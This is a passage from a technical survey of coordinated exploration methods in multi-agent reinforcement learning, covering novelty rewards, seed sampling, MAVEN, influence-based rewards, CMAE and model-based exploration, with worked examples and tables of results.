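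Suppose now that agent A has visited a cell once and agent B has visited it 100 times. The cell's novelty is 1 for A and 100^−0.7, or about 0.04, for B. The table shows the novelty reward each agent would receive for visiting the cell.

| Reward | A (1 visit) | B (100 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 0.04 |
| Minimum | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Covering | 1 | 0 |
| Burrowing | 0 | 0.04 |
| Leader-follower, A leads | 0 | 0 |
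| Leader-follower, B leads | 1 | 0.04 |

Burrowing can draw A into new territory, even though A gets nothing for entering a cell it hardly knows. Suppose A has visited a cell at the edge of explored territory twice and B has visited it once. The novelty is 0.62 for A and 1 for B, so the burrowing reward is 0.62 for A and nothing for B. By A's tenth visit, its reward is down to 0.20. A therefore gets the largest rewards in cells it knows only slightly better than B does, and as those rewards shrink, it moves on to the cells beyond. B gets nothing for following, so a small accidental lead can grow into a division of territory. Iqbal and Sha compare this behaviour to depth-first search, since each agent continues into a region until it reaches a dead end.

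Covering has the opposite effect. In the cell that A has visited twice and B once, B receives a reward of 1 and A receives nothing. If B visits twice more, bringing its total to three, only A would then earn a reward there, so the agents keep changing places.

The minimum reward is 0.62 for both agents, and it falls for both when A goes back. It discourages repetition but, like the pooled counts in the four-rooms example, does not determine which agent should go where. Burrowing can determine this because it treats the agents differently as soon as their histories differ.

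Covering doesn't quite meet the first condition in its plain meaning. Suppose A has visited a cell three times and B once. The novelty is 0.46 for A and 1 for B, with an average of 0.73, so A receives nothing. After B's tenth visit, B's novelty is 0.20 and the average is 0.33, so A now receives 0.46. The cell has become more rewarding for A because B has visited it more. The derivative in the formal condition doesn't capture this change because it is zero on both sides of the jump.

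### Learning which reward to use

It is often impossible to know in advance which of the five rewards will suit a task, so Iqbal and Sha train five policies for each agent simultaneously, one for each reward. At any given time, all agents use the policy for the same reward.

All experience goes into a shared store called a replay buffer. The learning algorithm, a multi-agent form of soft actor-critic, can train one policy on actions taken by another. An episode played with the burrowing policies can therefore also improve the covering policies, and the method only has to calculate the covering reward for the stored observations. Each policy is trained to maximize the task return plus β times the return from its own novelty reward, with β = 0.1 in the experiments.

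A selector chooses among the rewards at the start of each episode. It keeps one number φⱼ for each reward j and picks that reward with a probability Π(j) proportional to exp(φⱼ). This is Boltzmann exploration with ways of exploring in place of actions. After an episode with reward h, the selector makes h more likely if

R − b − ln Π(h)/η

is positive, and less likely if it is negative. R is the task return from the episode, and b is the average past return of the five rewards, weighted by their current probabilities. The last term favours rewards that the selector rarely picks. With η = 5, the value in the three main tasks, it adds 0.60 for a reward that the selector picks 5% of the time and only 0.02 for one that it picks 90% of the time. Without it, the selector could settle too early on a reward that did well at first.

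### Hunting for treasure

Iqbal and Sha designed three tasks that require different kinds of coordination. In all of them, the agents search a map for treasure. Any agent that collects a treasure allowed by the task earns a reward for the whole team, and every step brings a small penalty.

- In the spread-out task, the team must collect all the treasures on the map.
- In the gather-together task, all agents must reach the same treasure.
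- In the own-treasure task, each agent must find the one assigned to it.

The first environment is a grid world with two to four agents. It replaces one action in ten with a random move, and "wormholes" open from time to time and send any agent that steps into them back to its starting position. The second environment is VizDoom, a research platform built on the three-dimensional shooter Doom. Two agents see the map through small, first-person greyscale images and can turn left, turn right or go forward.

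The table gives the average number of treasures that teams of two found per episode, over six runs. The highest possible score is 2, which in the gather-together task means that both agents reached the treasure.

| Task | Independent | Minimum | Covering | Burrowing | Leader-follower | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, spread out | 0.14 | 1.62 | 0.13 | 1.98 | 0.18 | 2.00 |
| Grid, gather together | 2.00 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.83 |
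| Grid, own treasure | 1.39 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 2.00 |
| VizDoom, spread out | 0.94 | 1.57 | 0.16 | 1.94 | 0.61 | 1.98 |
| VizDoom, gather together | 1.52 | 1.53 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 1.93 | 1.23 |
| VizDoom, own treasure | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 1.64 |

The difference between independent and burrowing rewards in the first row is far too large to be chance, since the standard deviations across runs are 0.05 and 0.06. After 500,000 steps, halfway through training, agents with independent rewards were still exploring and had not learned the task. The order is reversed on the gather-together task in the grid world. Agents with minimum or burrowing rewards collect about one treasure per episode there, which suggests that one agent reaches the treasure while the reward keeps the other away.

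In the spread-out task, the probability that a wormhole opens rises by an average of 0.05 per step, ten times as fast as in the other two tasks. Exploration is therefore much easier in the gather-together task, which may partly explain why independent rewards do so well there. Iqbal and Sha also tuned their settings on the spread-out task with two agents and then used them elsewhere with few changes, so the first row shows the method under favourable conditions.

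Even in the task that suits it, the minimum reward can leave an agent with no reason to visit regions that hold treasure. In one of the runs Iqbal and Sha filmed, the same agent happened to be first to explore both of these regions. The other agent had never collected a treasure, so the task reward did not draw it there. Its novelty reward there was also low because of its teammate's visits, since the counts track where the team has been and not whether a place is valuable.

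### Where switching helps and where it hurts

In a single training run on the spread-out task, the selector matches the best fixed reward. Finding that reward by trial would require training a separate team with each fixed reward.

In the own-treasure task, the selector does better than any fixed reward. Burrowing alone averages 0.67 treasures in the grid world with a standard deviation of 1.03, as it would if two of the six runs found both treasures and the other four found none. This fits Iqbal and Sha's explanation that burrowing agents each pick a region early and stay there. An agent that picks the region with its teammate's treasure may never find its own. The selector can try other rewards until the agents' regions happen to match their assignments and only then choose burrowing, as it did in both runs that Iqbal and Sha examined closely.

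Independent rewards fail here for a different reason, known as detachment. The maps have long branching paths, and an agent that turns to a new branch sometimes forgets how to get back to an old one. The selector's advantage on this task depends on careful tuning. In the first version of the paper, the selector averaged 1.18, less than the 1.39 from independent rewards.

The selector's main weakness appeared with larger teams. The table shows results in the grid world, where the maximum score equals the number of agents.

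| Task | Independent | Minimum | Covering | Burrowing | Leader-follower | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out, 3 agents | 1.16 | 1.49 | 0.00 | 2.06 | 0.34 | 2.23 |
| Spread out, 4 agents | 0.84 | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.90 | 1.17 | 2.04 |
| Gather together, 3 agents | 2.66 | 1.11 | 0.54 | 1.80 | 3.00 | 1.80 |
| Gather together, 4 agents | 1.83 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 1.99 | 2.66 | 2.54 |

When three agents must gather, leader-follower rewards succeed in every run, but the selector finds only 1.80. Iqbal and Sha suggest that in this task the team must commit to one way of exploring early in training, whereas the selector spends that time trying all five. The same thing happens in VizDoom.

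Results also vary more as teams grow. The leader-follower average for four agents is 2.66 with a standard deviation of 2.06, which would result if four runs found everything and two found nothing. In the spread-out task, no method finds much more than half of the four treasures.

A final task changes what the team needs partway through. Two agents start in a central room with two paths and must solve either the spread-out or the gather-together task. When they finish, doors open to two more paths, where they must solve the other task, and the stages continue to alternate. The selector finds 4.03 treasures on average, roughly two complete stages, compared with 3.04 for independent rewards and 1.96 for burrowing, which finds the fewest. The standard deviations are 0.97 for the selector and 1.33 for independent rewards, so with six runs each, the size of the selector's advantage over independent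 rewards is uncertain. The selector can change rewards without losing what the team has learned because all five sets of policies train on the same experience and the same task reward. Once the team can solve the first stage with one set, the others learn to solve it too.

The best form of coordination therefore depends on the task, and sometimes on how far the team has progressed with it. A team that spreads out perfectly can still fail if the task requires its members to be in the same place. For a single agent, by contrast, rewarding unfamiliar states is at least a sensible approach.

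### Why not count joint positions?

A simpler method treats the team as one agent and counts how often its members have occupied their current combination of positions. Iqbal and Sha tried this with two agents in the grid world. Agents rewarded this way learned more slowly than those using the selector in all three tasks.

A joint count makes sure the team eventually searches every combination, but most new combinations contain no new place. Suppose A stays in a cell it has visited a hundred times, while B walks through 50 cells that both agents know well. If A has never been in its cell while B was in those others, the team receives the full novelty reward at all 50 steps and discovers nothing about the map. The count also ignores the distance between the agents, so a new combination in which they stand side by side earns as much as one in which they search opposite ends of the building.

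The number of combinations makes this worse. Iqbal and Sha counted visits on the VizDoom map using a grid of 30 by 26 bins, which gives 780 positions for one agent and 608,400 for two, while training lasted a million steps. A joint count is still the natural choice when the reward depends on a particular combination, as in the task with the door and the switches. Among the three treasure tasks, only the one in which all agents must find the same treasure requires anything similar.

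The agents did need some form of novelty reward, though. Without one, the same learning algorithm failed on all three tasks with two agents. QMIX, a leading cooperative method that combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team, also failed on all three. MAVEN, an extension of QMIX, failed on them too. It coordinates exploration by making agents commit to a shared plan for an episode, but it does not reward them for reaching new states.

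### What the agents had to know

The framework allows any measure of novelty, but the experiments used only counts of known positions. Even in VizDoom, where the agents chose their actions from images, the method calculated novelty rewards from coordinates supplied by the simulator. Iqbal and Sha say their results extend beyond grid worlds provided there is a reliable way to measure novelty. The VizDoom experiments show that the rewards work with image-based policies, but don't test whether learned measures of novelty are accurate enough to compare between agents.

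Covering and burrowing depend on whether an agent's novelty is above or below the team's average, so every agent's novelty must be on the same scale. With counts, a novelty of 0.62 means two visits, whichever agent it is. But two networks trained separately by random network distillation may give errors of different sizes for equally familiar images. If agent A's errors were always larger than agent B's, A would count as the less experienced agent everywhere, and burrowing would never reward it.

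Agents with different sensors face a related obstacle. A drone's novelty function for aerial photographs cannot score what a ground robot sees. The two robots would need a common description of places, such as map coordinates, which a simulator can supply during training.

### Coordinating actions instead of visits

Like Iqbal and Sha, Christianos (2019) saw a gap. In *Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, his master's thesis at Heriot-Watt University from August of that year, he noted that researchers often let agents share information during training to improve their value estimates, but had not studied how to use it for efficient exploration. His three methods coordinate which joint actions the agents try, without giving them a novelty reward.

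The simplest method is centralised ε-greedy, in which the whole team shares one random draw instead of each agent deciding separately whether to explore. With probability ε all agents act at random, and otherwise each takes the action it currently prefers. For example, two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma might both prefer to defect, with ε set to 0.2. If they explore separately, they cooperate together in 1% of rounds and one exploits the other in 18%, because each cooperates 10% of the time. With a shared draw, they cooperate together in 5% of rounds and one exploits the other in 10%. Christianos ran 1,000 pairs of Q-learners at each of several values of ε between 0.1 and 0.9, and at every value more pairs settled on mutual cooperation with the shared draw than with separate ones.

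This partial coordination, in which agents agree on when to explore but not on what to try, gave no benefit in Bab and Brafman's grid game. It works better in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only four joint actions, so players who explore at the same time reach mutual cooperation reasonably often. In a task with many actions or a long sequence of steps, agents that explore at the same time must still find good joint behavior mostly by luck.

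The second method is a form of Thompson sampling for neural networks. It relies on dropout, which switches off a random part of a network each time it runs. The resulting actions vary most where the network is uncertain, much as if the agent had drawn one of many plausible policies. Christianos added this to MADDPG, a leading method of centralised training with decentralised execution.

His third method coordinates the agents' exploratory actions directly. The first agent chooses an action a₁ from its own observation. The second receives a₁ along with its own observation before choosing a₂, the third receives both earlier actions, and so on. For two agents, the probability of a joint action is then

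P(a₁, a₂) = P(a₁) P(a₂ | a₁)

so the second agent can respond to what the first is about to try. Extra networks make these choices during training only. The ordinary policies, which do not see teammates' actions, learn from the resulting experience and take over afterwards.

Christianos tested the methods on level-based foraging, a grid game in which two agents collect food. Each agent and each piece of food has a level, and agents next to a piece of food can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the food's level. The rewards in an episode add up to 1 if the agents collect all the food. The table gives each method's best average performance, with a dash where he did not report a result.

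| Game | Standard MADDPG | Separate ε-greedy | Centralised ε-greedy | Thompson sampling | Actions in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 grid, 2 foods | 0.334 | 0.480 | 0.505 | 0.848 | – |
| 8×8 grid, 3 foods | 0.256 | 0.434 | 0.483 | 0.861 | – |
| 10×10 grid, 4 foods | – | – | – | 0.687 | 0.729 |
| 6×6 grid, 1 food, always needs both agents | 0.071 | 0.365 | 0.373 | 0.354 | 0.452 |
| 8×8 grid, 2 foods, always need both agents | 0.008 | 0.081 | 0.086 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

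The largest improvement, in the first two rows, comes from Thompson sampling and does not involve coordination. Centralised ε-greedy does only slightly better than separate ε-greedy. Choosing actions in sequence helps more clearly, mostly by speeding up learning. On the 10×10 grid it reached its best performance in fewer than 7 million steps, while Thompson sampling needed more than 10 million. The evidence is weaker for the small game that always needs both agents, because Christianos ran each method 20 times and left the runs that learned nothing useful out of the learning curves.

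No method learned the last game. Two agents choosing at random among their five actions rarely both reach the food, and even when they stand next to it, they load it together only once in 25 steps on average. After many zero rewards, the networks predict with little uncertainty that every action is worthless. Thompson sampling then almost stops exploring, because it depends on that uncertainty. ε-greedy agents continue to take some random actions, which may explain their slightly higher scores. A novelty reward could have brought the agents to more combinations of positions, but the thesis did not test one.

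Christianos later worked with Schäfer and Stefano Albrecht on shared experience actor-critic (2020), in which each agent also learns from its teammates' experience. According to *Filippos Christianos*, the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' profile of his research, the method consistently outperformed existing ones in environments with sparse rewards, and in some of the harder environments agents learned nothing without sharing. Sharing experience also addresses the failure that Iqbal and Sha filmed, since an agent that has never reached the treasure can learn its value from the experience of a teammate that has.

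## 2018 to 2022: shared plans, influence and common goals

Novelty rewards don't help two agents carry out a long plan together, or help an agent learn that standing on a switch would let its teammate through a door. Between 2018 and 2022, several groups of researchers tried other approaches to coordinated exploration. They made agents commit to a plan, rewarded them for affecting each other, gave them a common goal, or trained them to gather data where a model of the environment was still unreliable.

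### Agents that commit to different guesses

In *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018) studied agents that learn the same task in parallel. Each agent works in its own copy of the environment, as when a web service gives every user a separate agent. The agents share their observations immediately. One agent's actions never affect another's environment, so the only coordination problem is deciding which agent should try what.

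Dimakopoulou and Van Roy argue that such agents must adapt as soon as new data arrive, stay committed to plans that take many steps, and divide what there is to learn among themselves. Two standard methods each fail to meet one of these requirements. If every agent uses Thompson sampling and draws a new hypothesis at each step, each keeps changing its plan before completing it. If every agent is optimistic, they all calculate the same confidence bounds from the same data and head for the same place.

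Their remedy, seed sampling, gives each agent some random numbers, its seed, which it keeps throughout. Suppose the agents' shared belief about an unknown reward is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An agent whose seed for that reward is z acts as if the reward were

μ + σz

If the shared estimate of a reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, an agent with z = 1.5 values the reward at 15 and may set out to collect it. A teammate with z = −1 values it at −10 and goes elsewhere. If a third agent then collects the reward and observes a value of 3, with noise of standard deviation 1, the shared mean becomes 2.97 and the standard deviation 0.995. Each agent keeps its z, so only the new evidence changes its valuation. The first agent's value falls to about 4.5 and the second's rises to about 2.

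The first test problem is a line of 100 places. One end gives a reward of 100, the other a penalty of 100, and each step in between a penalty of 1. The agents start in the middle and don't know which end is which, but when one agent reaches either end, all of them find out. With seed sampling, about half the agents set off in each direction and keep going. An agent that draws a new hypothesis at every step in effect moves left or right at random. It reaches an end within the 150 steps allowed only about once in 10,000 attempts, although walking straight there takes at most 50 steps. In the simulations, adding more agents of this kind did not improve their average result.

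Optimistic agents did well on the line because they could learn what they needed by going to either end. They failed on a second problem with ten chains, each with an unknown payoff at its end. An agent can't change chains once it has chosen one. The agents expected the same average payoff from every chain but were slightly less certain about some than others, with standard deviations from 10.05 to 10.49, so all the optimistic agents began with the most uncertain chain. They needed 100,000 agents to reduce the average regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, to the level that seed sampling reached with 100.

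In a third problem, 10,000 agents looked for the most rewarding ten-step path through a random network of 100 places. Compared with seed sampling, total regret was 49.9% higher for the optimistic agents and 191% higher for agents that kept drawing new hypotheses.

Seeds divide the work only by chance, so they reduce redundant exploration but don't eliminate it, as in the example with four rooms. They suit large groups better than small ones. If ten agents each pick one of ten equally promising chains at random, they cover 6.5 of them on average. Two agents facing two equally promising directions choose the same one half the time.

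The 2018 experiments used small environments in which the agents could calculate their beliefs exactly. A follow-up, *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), combined seeds with learned value functions to handle problems of practical size. *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still used seed sampling as its closest baseline. It dealt with environments that differ between agents, whereas seed sampling assumes identical copies. Neither setting includes the door and the switches, where one agent's position determines where another can go.

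### One plan for a whole episode

When agents do affect each other, they may all need to follow the same plan, and independent random actions almost never produce a long one. Suppose two agents with five actions each must carry out a particular sequence of ten joint actions. If both act at random, they get each step right with probability 1/25 and the whole sequence with probability 1/25¹⁰, or about one in 95 trillion. They could instead draw one of 16 joint plans at random at the start of each episode and stick to it. If one of those plans contains the sequence, they will carry it out about once in 16 episodes. The difficulty is then learning a useful set of plans.

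*MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) addressed this difficulty with a shared random variable z. A high-level policy picks z at the start of each episode, all agents receive it, and each agent's action-value estimates depend on it. Changing z can therefore change the whole team's behaviour at once. The high-level policy learns from the task return which values of z to choose.

Nothing so far prevents all the values of z from leading to the same behaviour. MAVEN therefore also trains the agents to increase the mutual information between z and the trajectory τ, the record of what the team did in the episode:

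I(z; τ) = H(z) − H(z | τ)

H(z) is the uncertainty about z before the episode, and H(z | τ) is the uncertainty that remains once the trajectory is known. If z has 16 equally likely values, the mutual information is ln 16, or about 2.8, when every value produces recognisably different behaviour, and 0 when they all produce the same behaviour. The mutual information is too hard to calculate exactly, so a second network learns to guess z from the trajectory, and how well it guesses gives a lower bound.

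Mahajan and colleagues designed MAVEN to correct a weakness in QMIX, which requires the team's value never to fall when one agent's own value rises. Each agent can then choose its best action by itself, but QMIX cannot represent a game in which one agent's best action depends on what the others do. They illustrate this with a game for two agents:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10.4 | 0 | 10 |
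| **B** | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **C** | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The best outcome is for both agents to choose A. But with a partner that acts at random, A gives an average reward of 6.8, while C always gives 10. After trying all nine combinations equally often, QMIX estimated the value of both choosing A at 6.08 and of both choosing C at 11.87, so its agents chose C. This is the same relative overgeneralisation as in the penalty game, but it occurs here even though QMIX learns from joint actions and was trained on every payoff. Mahajan and colleagues conclude from their analysis that, with a fixed number of steps, a higher rate of random exploration makes QMIX less likely to learn the best action.

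In a ten-step version of the problem, the best plan begins with one joint action and requires a different one at the end, for a total reward of 13. QMIX learned a plan worth 10, while MAVEN learned the best one. In battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit, MAVEN did much better than QMIX on two of the hardest maps, including one where six units face 24 enemies, and about as well on easier ones.

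Mahajan and colleagues note that these battles are a poor test of exploration because the fighting starts almost immediately. They built a map with two corridors leading to the enemy and closed the shorter one halfway through training. MAVEN soon switched to the long corridor, but QMIX never recovered. A separate test with 16 values of z showed that both parts of the method contributed, since performance fell when the high-level policy chose among the values at random and fell further without the mutual information term.

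However, sixteen plans can be easy to tell apart even if they all keep the agents near the entrance of a large building. If none of the plans reaches the reward, the high-level policy cannot learn which one to prefer. This may be why MAVEN failed on Iqbal and Sha's treasure tasks.

### Influence on what a teammate does

A different line of work began with the observation that agents who coordinate must affect each other. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paid an agent for actions that change what others do. Suppose agent j sees agent k's action before choosing its own. Agent k's influence reward is the difference between j's actual policy and its average policy over the actions k could have taken:

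Σ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ln [ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) / p(aⱼ | s) ]

The sum runs over j's possible actions. For example, if k signals left or right equally often and j follows the signal 90% of the time, j's average policy is an even split, and k earns

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

at every step. If j ignores the signal, k earns nothing.

In their first, simple test, one agent is trapped in a box while another can either open the box or keep collecting apples, which never run out. An ordinary learner never opened the box, but an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes, because a freed teammate behaves very differently from a trapped one.

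The main experiments used two games for five agents with separate rewards. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it cleans. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly if the agents pick too many. The influence reward came in three versions. The basic one uses the other agents' policies directly, the second rewards influence through messages, and the third has each agent learn to predict what the others will do, which removes the need for centralised training. The table gives the total reward of all five agents at the end of training.

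| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with predicted actions | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat ordinary learners in both games, but none beat the earlier method in both. The Harvest figures also leave out runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples. Those runs had misleadingly high totals because the apples grew back faster with one fewer picker.

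In Cleanup, one agent trained for influence learned to move only when it was going after an apple. A teammate that couldn't see the apples could tell from its movement whether there were any. The signal helps a team use what one member has found, but it doesn't lead anyone to a new place. An agent can earn the same influence reward from the same signal for as long as its teammates respond, whereas a novelty reward fades with repetition. Jaques and colleagues also warn that an agent might influence others in ways that don't help them. So Iqbal and Sha had reason to set this work aside.

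### Influence on where a teammate can go

In *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) also rewarded agents for influence, but for changing what happens to a teammate, such as whether it gets through a door, rather than which action the teammate chooses. Like Iqbal and Sha that same year, they described a gap in the literature. They wrote that research on exploration was largely missing for teams whose members affect each other's movements. They classed seed sampling and Iqbal and Sha's rewards as methods for teams whose members do not.

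Their agents begin with ordinary novelty rewards for their own states. Each also earns an influence reward, for which Wang and colleagues propose two formulas. The first, exploration via information-theoretic influence (EITI), pays agent 1

ln [ p(s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) ]

when agent 2 arrives in state s₂′. The top line is the probability of that arrival given what both agents did, and the bottom line is its probability given only agent 2's state and action. If agent 1 made no difference, the two are equal and the reward is zero.

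Suppose agent 2 often tries to walk through a door that opens only while agent 1 stands on a switch. At first, agent 1 is on the switch in one of every ten attempts. When agent 2 gets through, agent 1 receives a reward of ln(1/0.1), or 2.3. When the door stays shut because agent 1 is elsewhere, the reward is only ln(1/0.9), or 0.1, so agent 1 has a strong incentive to use the switch. But once it stands there half the time, its reward is ln 2, or 0.7, whether it opens the door or keeps it shut.

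The second formula, exploration via decision-theoretic influence (EDTI), also takes account of what the effect is worth to agent 2:

u₂ + γ ( 1 − p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) ) V₂(s′)

Here u₂ is agent 2's novelty reward, and V₂(s′) is the return agent 2 can expect from the new joint state, including both task and novelty rewards. Suppose this return is 8 when agent 2 is beyond the door and 2 when it is in front of it. If agent 1 uses the switch half the time and γ is close to 1, the second term is about 4 when agent 1 opens the door and 1 when it does not, so agent 1 still has an incentive to open it.

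Wang and colleagues' first task was the one with a door and two switches, on a 30-by-30 grid. One agent must use the switch in the first room to hold the door open while the other goes through. The second agent must then find the other switch and let the first one in. Agents with separate novelty rewards did not learn this, even when they also had Jaques and colleagues' influence reward. Agents trained with either of Wang and colleagues' methods learned the task. Iqbal and Sha's method and a central controller with a novelty reward for joint states also succeeded, but more slowly.

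A second task added doors that led nowhere useful, so only two of its six switch-door pairs mattered for the reward. After 7,400 training updates, EITI still treated the three doors alike, while EDTI had singled out the two useful pairs and learned the task better. When every interaction was useful, EITI did better, because EDTI depended on value estimates that took time to become accurate.

Two further tasks tested cooperation over many steps. In one, two agents had to push a box to the wall of a 15-by-15 room, and the box moved only if both pushed in the same direction at the same time. None of the other methods earned much reward on this task. Because neither agent can move the box alone, the agents receive the influence reward for each joint push, long before the box reaches the wall.

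The other task was a variant of the Stag Hunt on a small island. Agents could spread out to collect nine treasures worth 10 each, or work together to catch a dangerous beast worth 300. The influence rewards drew both agents to the beast, where each could reduce the damage the other suffered, and they learned to catch it.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding agent 2's expected return to agent 1's reward without the probability ratio. This made the reward too noisy to be useful, because agent 1 then earned credit for whatever agent 2 discovered by itself.

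The method can't reward an influence before the agents have come across it. Agent 2 must have tried the door both with agent 1 on the switch and with agent 1 off it, and only the separate novelty rewards lead the agents to those positions. The method must also estimate both probabilities, which gets harder as the environment grows. On the task with the door, a table of counts had 100 million entries and used 1.6 gigabytes for each agent. A small neural network needed 0.6 megabytes, but its estimates were noisier and the agents took slightly longer to learn.

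### A common goal in a smaller space

In the box task, the reward depends only on the box's position. On a 15-by-15 grid, the box has 225 possible positions, but the box and two agents together have 225³, or about 11.4 million, combined positions. *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced cooperative multi-agent exploration (CMAE), a method that uses this difference. CMAE assumes that the reward usually depends on only a few of the joint state's variables, so it searches small sets of variables before larger ones.

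CMAE counts how often the team has seen each value of a variable, or each combination of values for a set of variables. It then measures how evenly the visits are spread with a normalised entropy,

−Σ p ln p / ln m

where p is the share of visits to each combination and m is the number of different combinations seen so far. The result is 1 if the visits are perfectly even and close to 0 if nearly all of them went to one combination. The search proceeds as follows:

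1. CMAE picks a set of variables at random, favouring those with low normalised entropy.
2. It draws a batch of past states from memory and selects the one whose values for those variables are rarest.
3. That state becomes the goal for the whole team, and all agents get a bonus when they reach it.
4. From time to time, CMAE adds larger sets to the search by combining the chosen set with one more variable.

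For instance, if a door has been shut in 99% of past states, the variable "door open or shut" has a normalised entropy of 0.08. CMAE is then about 2.5 times as likely to choose that variable as one whose values have been visited equally often. If it does, a state with the door open becomes the goal, and the agents practise returning to it, which requires one of them to stand on a switch.

The bonus trains a separate set of exploration policies, which the team uses less and less as training continues. The final policies learn from all the experience the team collects, but use only the task reward. The 2019 method with an extra exploring agent also kept exploration separate from the final policies.

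Liu and colleagues calculated the benefit of a common goal for a simple game in which two agents have l actions each. If the agents always aim for the joint action they have tried least, they see all l² joint actions in l² rounds. If they choose at random, they need

l² (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/l²)

rounds on average. With five actions each, this is 25 rounds against about 95. If only one agent's action affects the payoff, searching each agent's actions separately finds the best payoff within ten rounds. A search through the joint actions may need 21, because in the worst case the 20 joint actions without the best payoff all come first. (Bab and Brafman's agents had also coordinated on the least-tried joint action, but without reducing the number of combinations.)

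Liu and colleagues tested each method on three of Wang and colleagues' tasks for three million steps. CMAE solved all three every time. Q-learning failed completely, even with a novelty reward based on counts that the agents shared, and so did both influence methods. Liu and colleagues then let the influence methods continue for up to 500 million steps. The table shows how many steps each method needed to reach a given success rate, including on a version of the island task without treasures.

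| Task | Success rate | CMAE | EITI | EDTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One door, two switches | 80% | 2.4 million | 384 million | 381 million |
| Four rooms, three doors | 80% | 2.4 million | 448 million | 382 million |
| Heavy box | 80% | 2.3 million | 307 million | 160 million |
| Island, beast only | 50% | 13.9 million | over 500 million | over 500 million |

Wang and colleagues had plotted their results against the number of training updates, which hid how many steps their methods needed, since a single update used 16,384 steps by default. Part of the gap comes from the learning algorithms. CMAE used Q-learning, which can reuse old experience, while the influence methods used an algorithm that needs fresh experience for every update. The failure of Q-learning with shared counts is therefore better evidence that the common goals helped, because it used the same learning algorithm as CMAE.

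These tasks also suit CMAE very well. The state is a short list of coordinates and whether each door is open, so one or two variables describe what the team needs to discover. StarCraft battles have many more variables, including the position and health of every unit. Liu and colleagues searched only sets of up to three variables and rewarded only wins.

| Battle | QMIX | QMIX with shared counts | CMAE |
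|---|---|---|---|
| Three marines against three marines | 0% | 12% | 48% |
| Two marines against one zealot | 0% | 20% | 44% |
| Three stalkers against five zealots | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The averages come from five runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points for CMAE in the first battle. In that battle, CMAE's success rate fell to 9% when it searched the full state space, and to 25% without separate exploration policies. The third battle can be won only by scattering the enemies and fighting them one at a time, which no method discovered. When the agents also received rewards for damaging the enemy, CMAE's advantage disappeared, and in the third battle it won 81% of the time, compared with 95% for the best alternative.

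CMAE chooses its goals from states the team has already seen, so its search extends outwards from those states. The number of possible sets of variables doubles with each additional variable and exceeds a million with 20. A search limited to sets of three would not cover a reward that depends on six variables together.

*FoX* (2023) reduces the space in another way. It describes a team's formation by the differences between its members, so many joint states count as one. It can compare each agent with its nearest teammate, its farthest teammate, both, or all its teammates. Using both the nearest and the farthest worked best, and for a team of five this takes at most ten comparisons, compared with twenty when using all teammates. The method adds two intrinsic rewards computed from the formations, one for exploration and one for awareness of the formation.

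Whether such a description helps depends on the task. It removes much irrelevant detail when the task depends only on the team's arrangement, such as whether it surrounds an enemy or stands in a line. But a description made up only of differences between agents would not change as a team walked through a building in the same arrangement, so a search for treasure would also need some record of location.

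### A model for the whole team

Agents can also save steps by learning a model of the environment and practising inside that model. *Centralized Model and Exploration Policy for Multi-Agent RL* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents MARCO, a method that does this for Dec-POMDPs, where an agent may have to base its actions on everything it has observed so far.

The number of possible policies in such an environment grows extremely fast with the length of the episode. Suppose each agent has two actions and makes one of two possible observations at each step. For an episode of three steps, an agent has 2⁷, or 128, ways of assigning actions to what it may have seen, and two agents together have 16,384. For six steps, the pair has about 8.5 × 10³⁷. A model of the environment doesn't have to grow with the length of the episode. If there are ten states and four joint actions, it has to cover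 only 40 combinations of state and joint action.

MARCO's model takes the full state and the joint action and predicts the next state, the reward, each agent's observation and whether the episode ends. Centralised training makes this possible, and the model avoids the non-stationarity that would affect a model for a single agent. A model based only on all the agents' current observations may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a light that comes on ten steps after someone flips a switch. The full state includes the countdown, which no agent observes.

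To decide where to collect data, MARCO trains several copies of the model and measures how much their predictions disagree. The exploration policies maximise

r + λ × (disagreement between the models)

where r is the predicted task reward and λ sets the weight on exploration. The copies agree where the team has plenty of data and disagree where it has little. Including the task reward keeps the team from studying parts of the environment that have nothing to do with its job. The exploration policies also learn inside the model, so they use no real steps until they go out to collect data.

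Each agent has its own exploration policy, because a single policy for the whole team would have to choose among all the joint actions. These exploration policies learn together, and the team's value is the sum of their individual values. Each one receives the full state, so an agent can take its teammates' positions into account when it heads for states the team knows little about. The policies for actual use learn separately in the model and receive only their own agent's observations.

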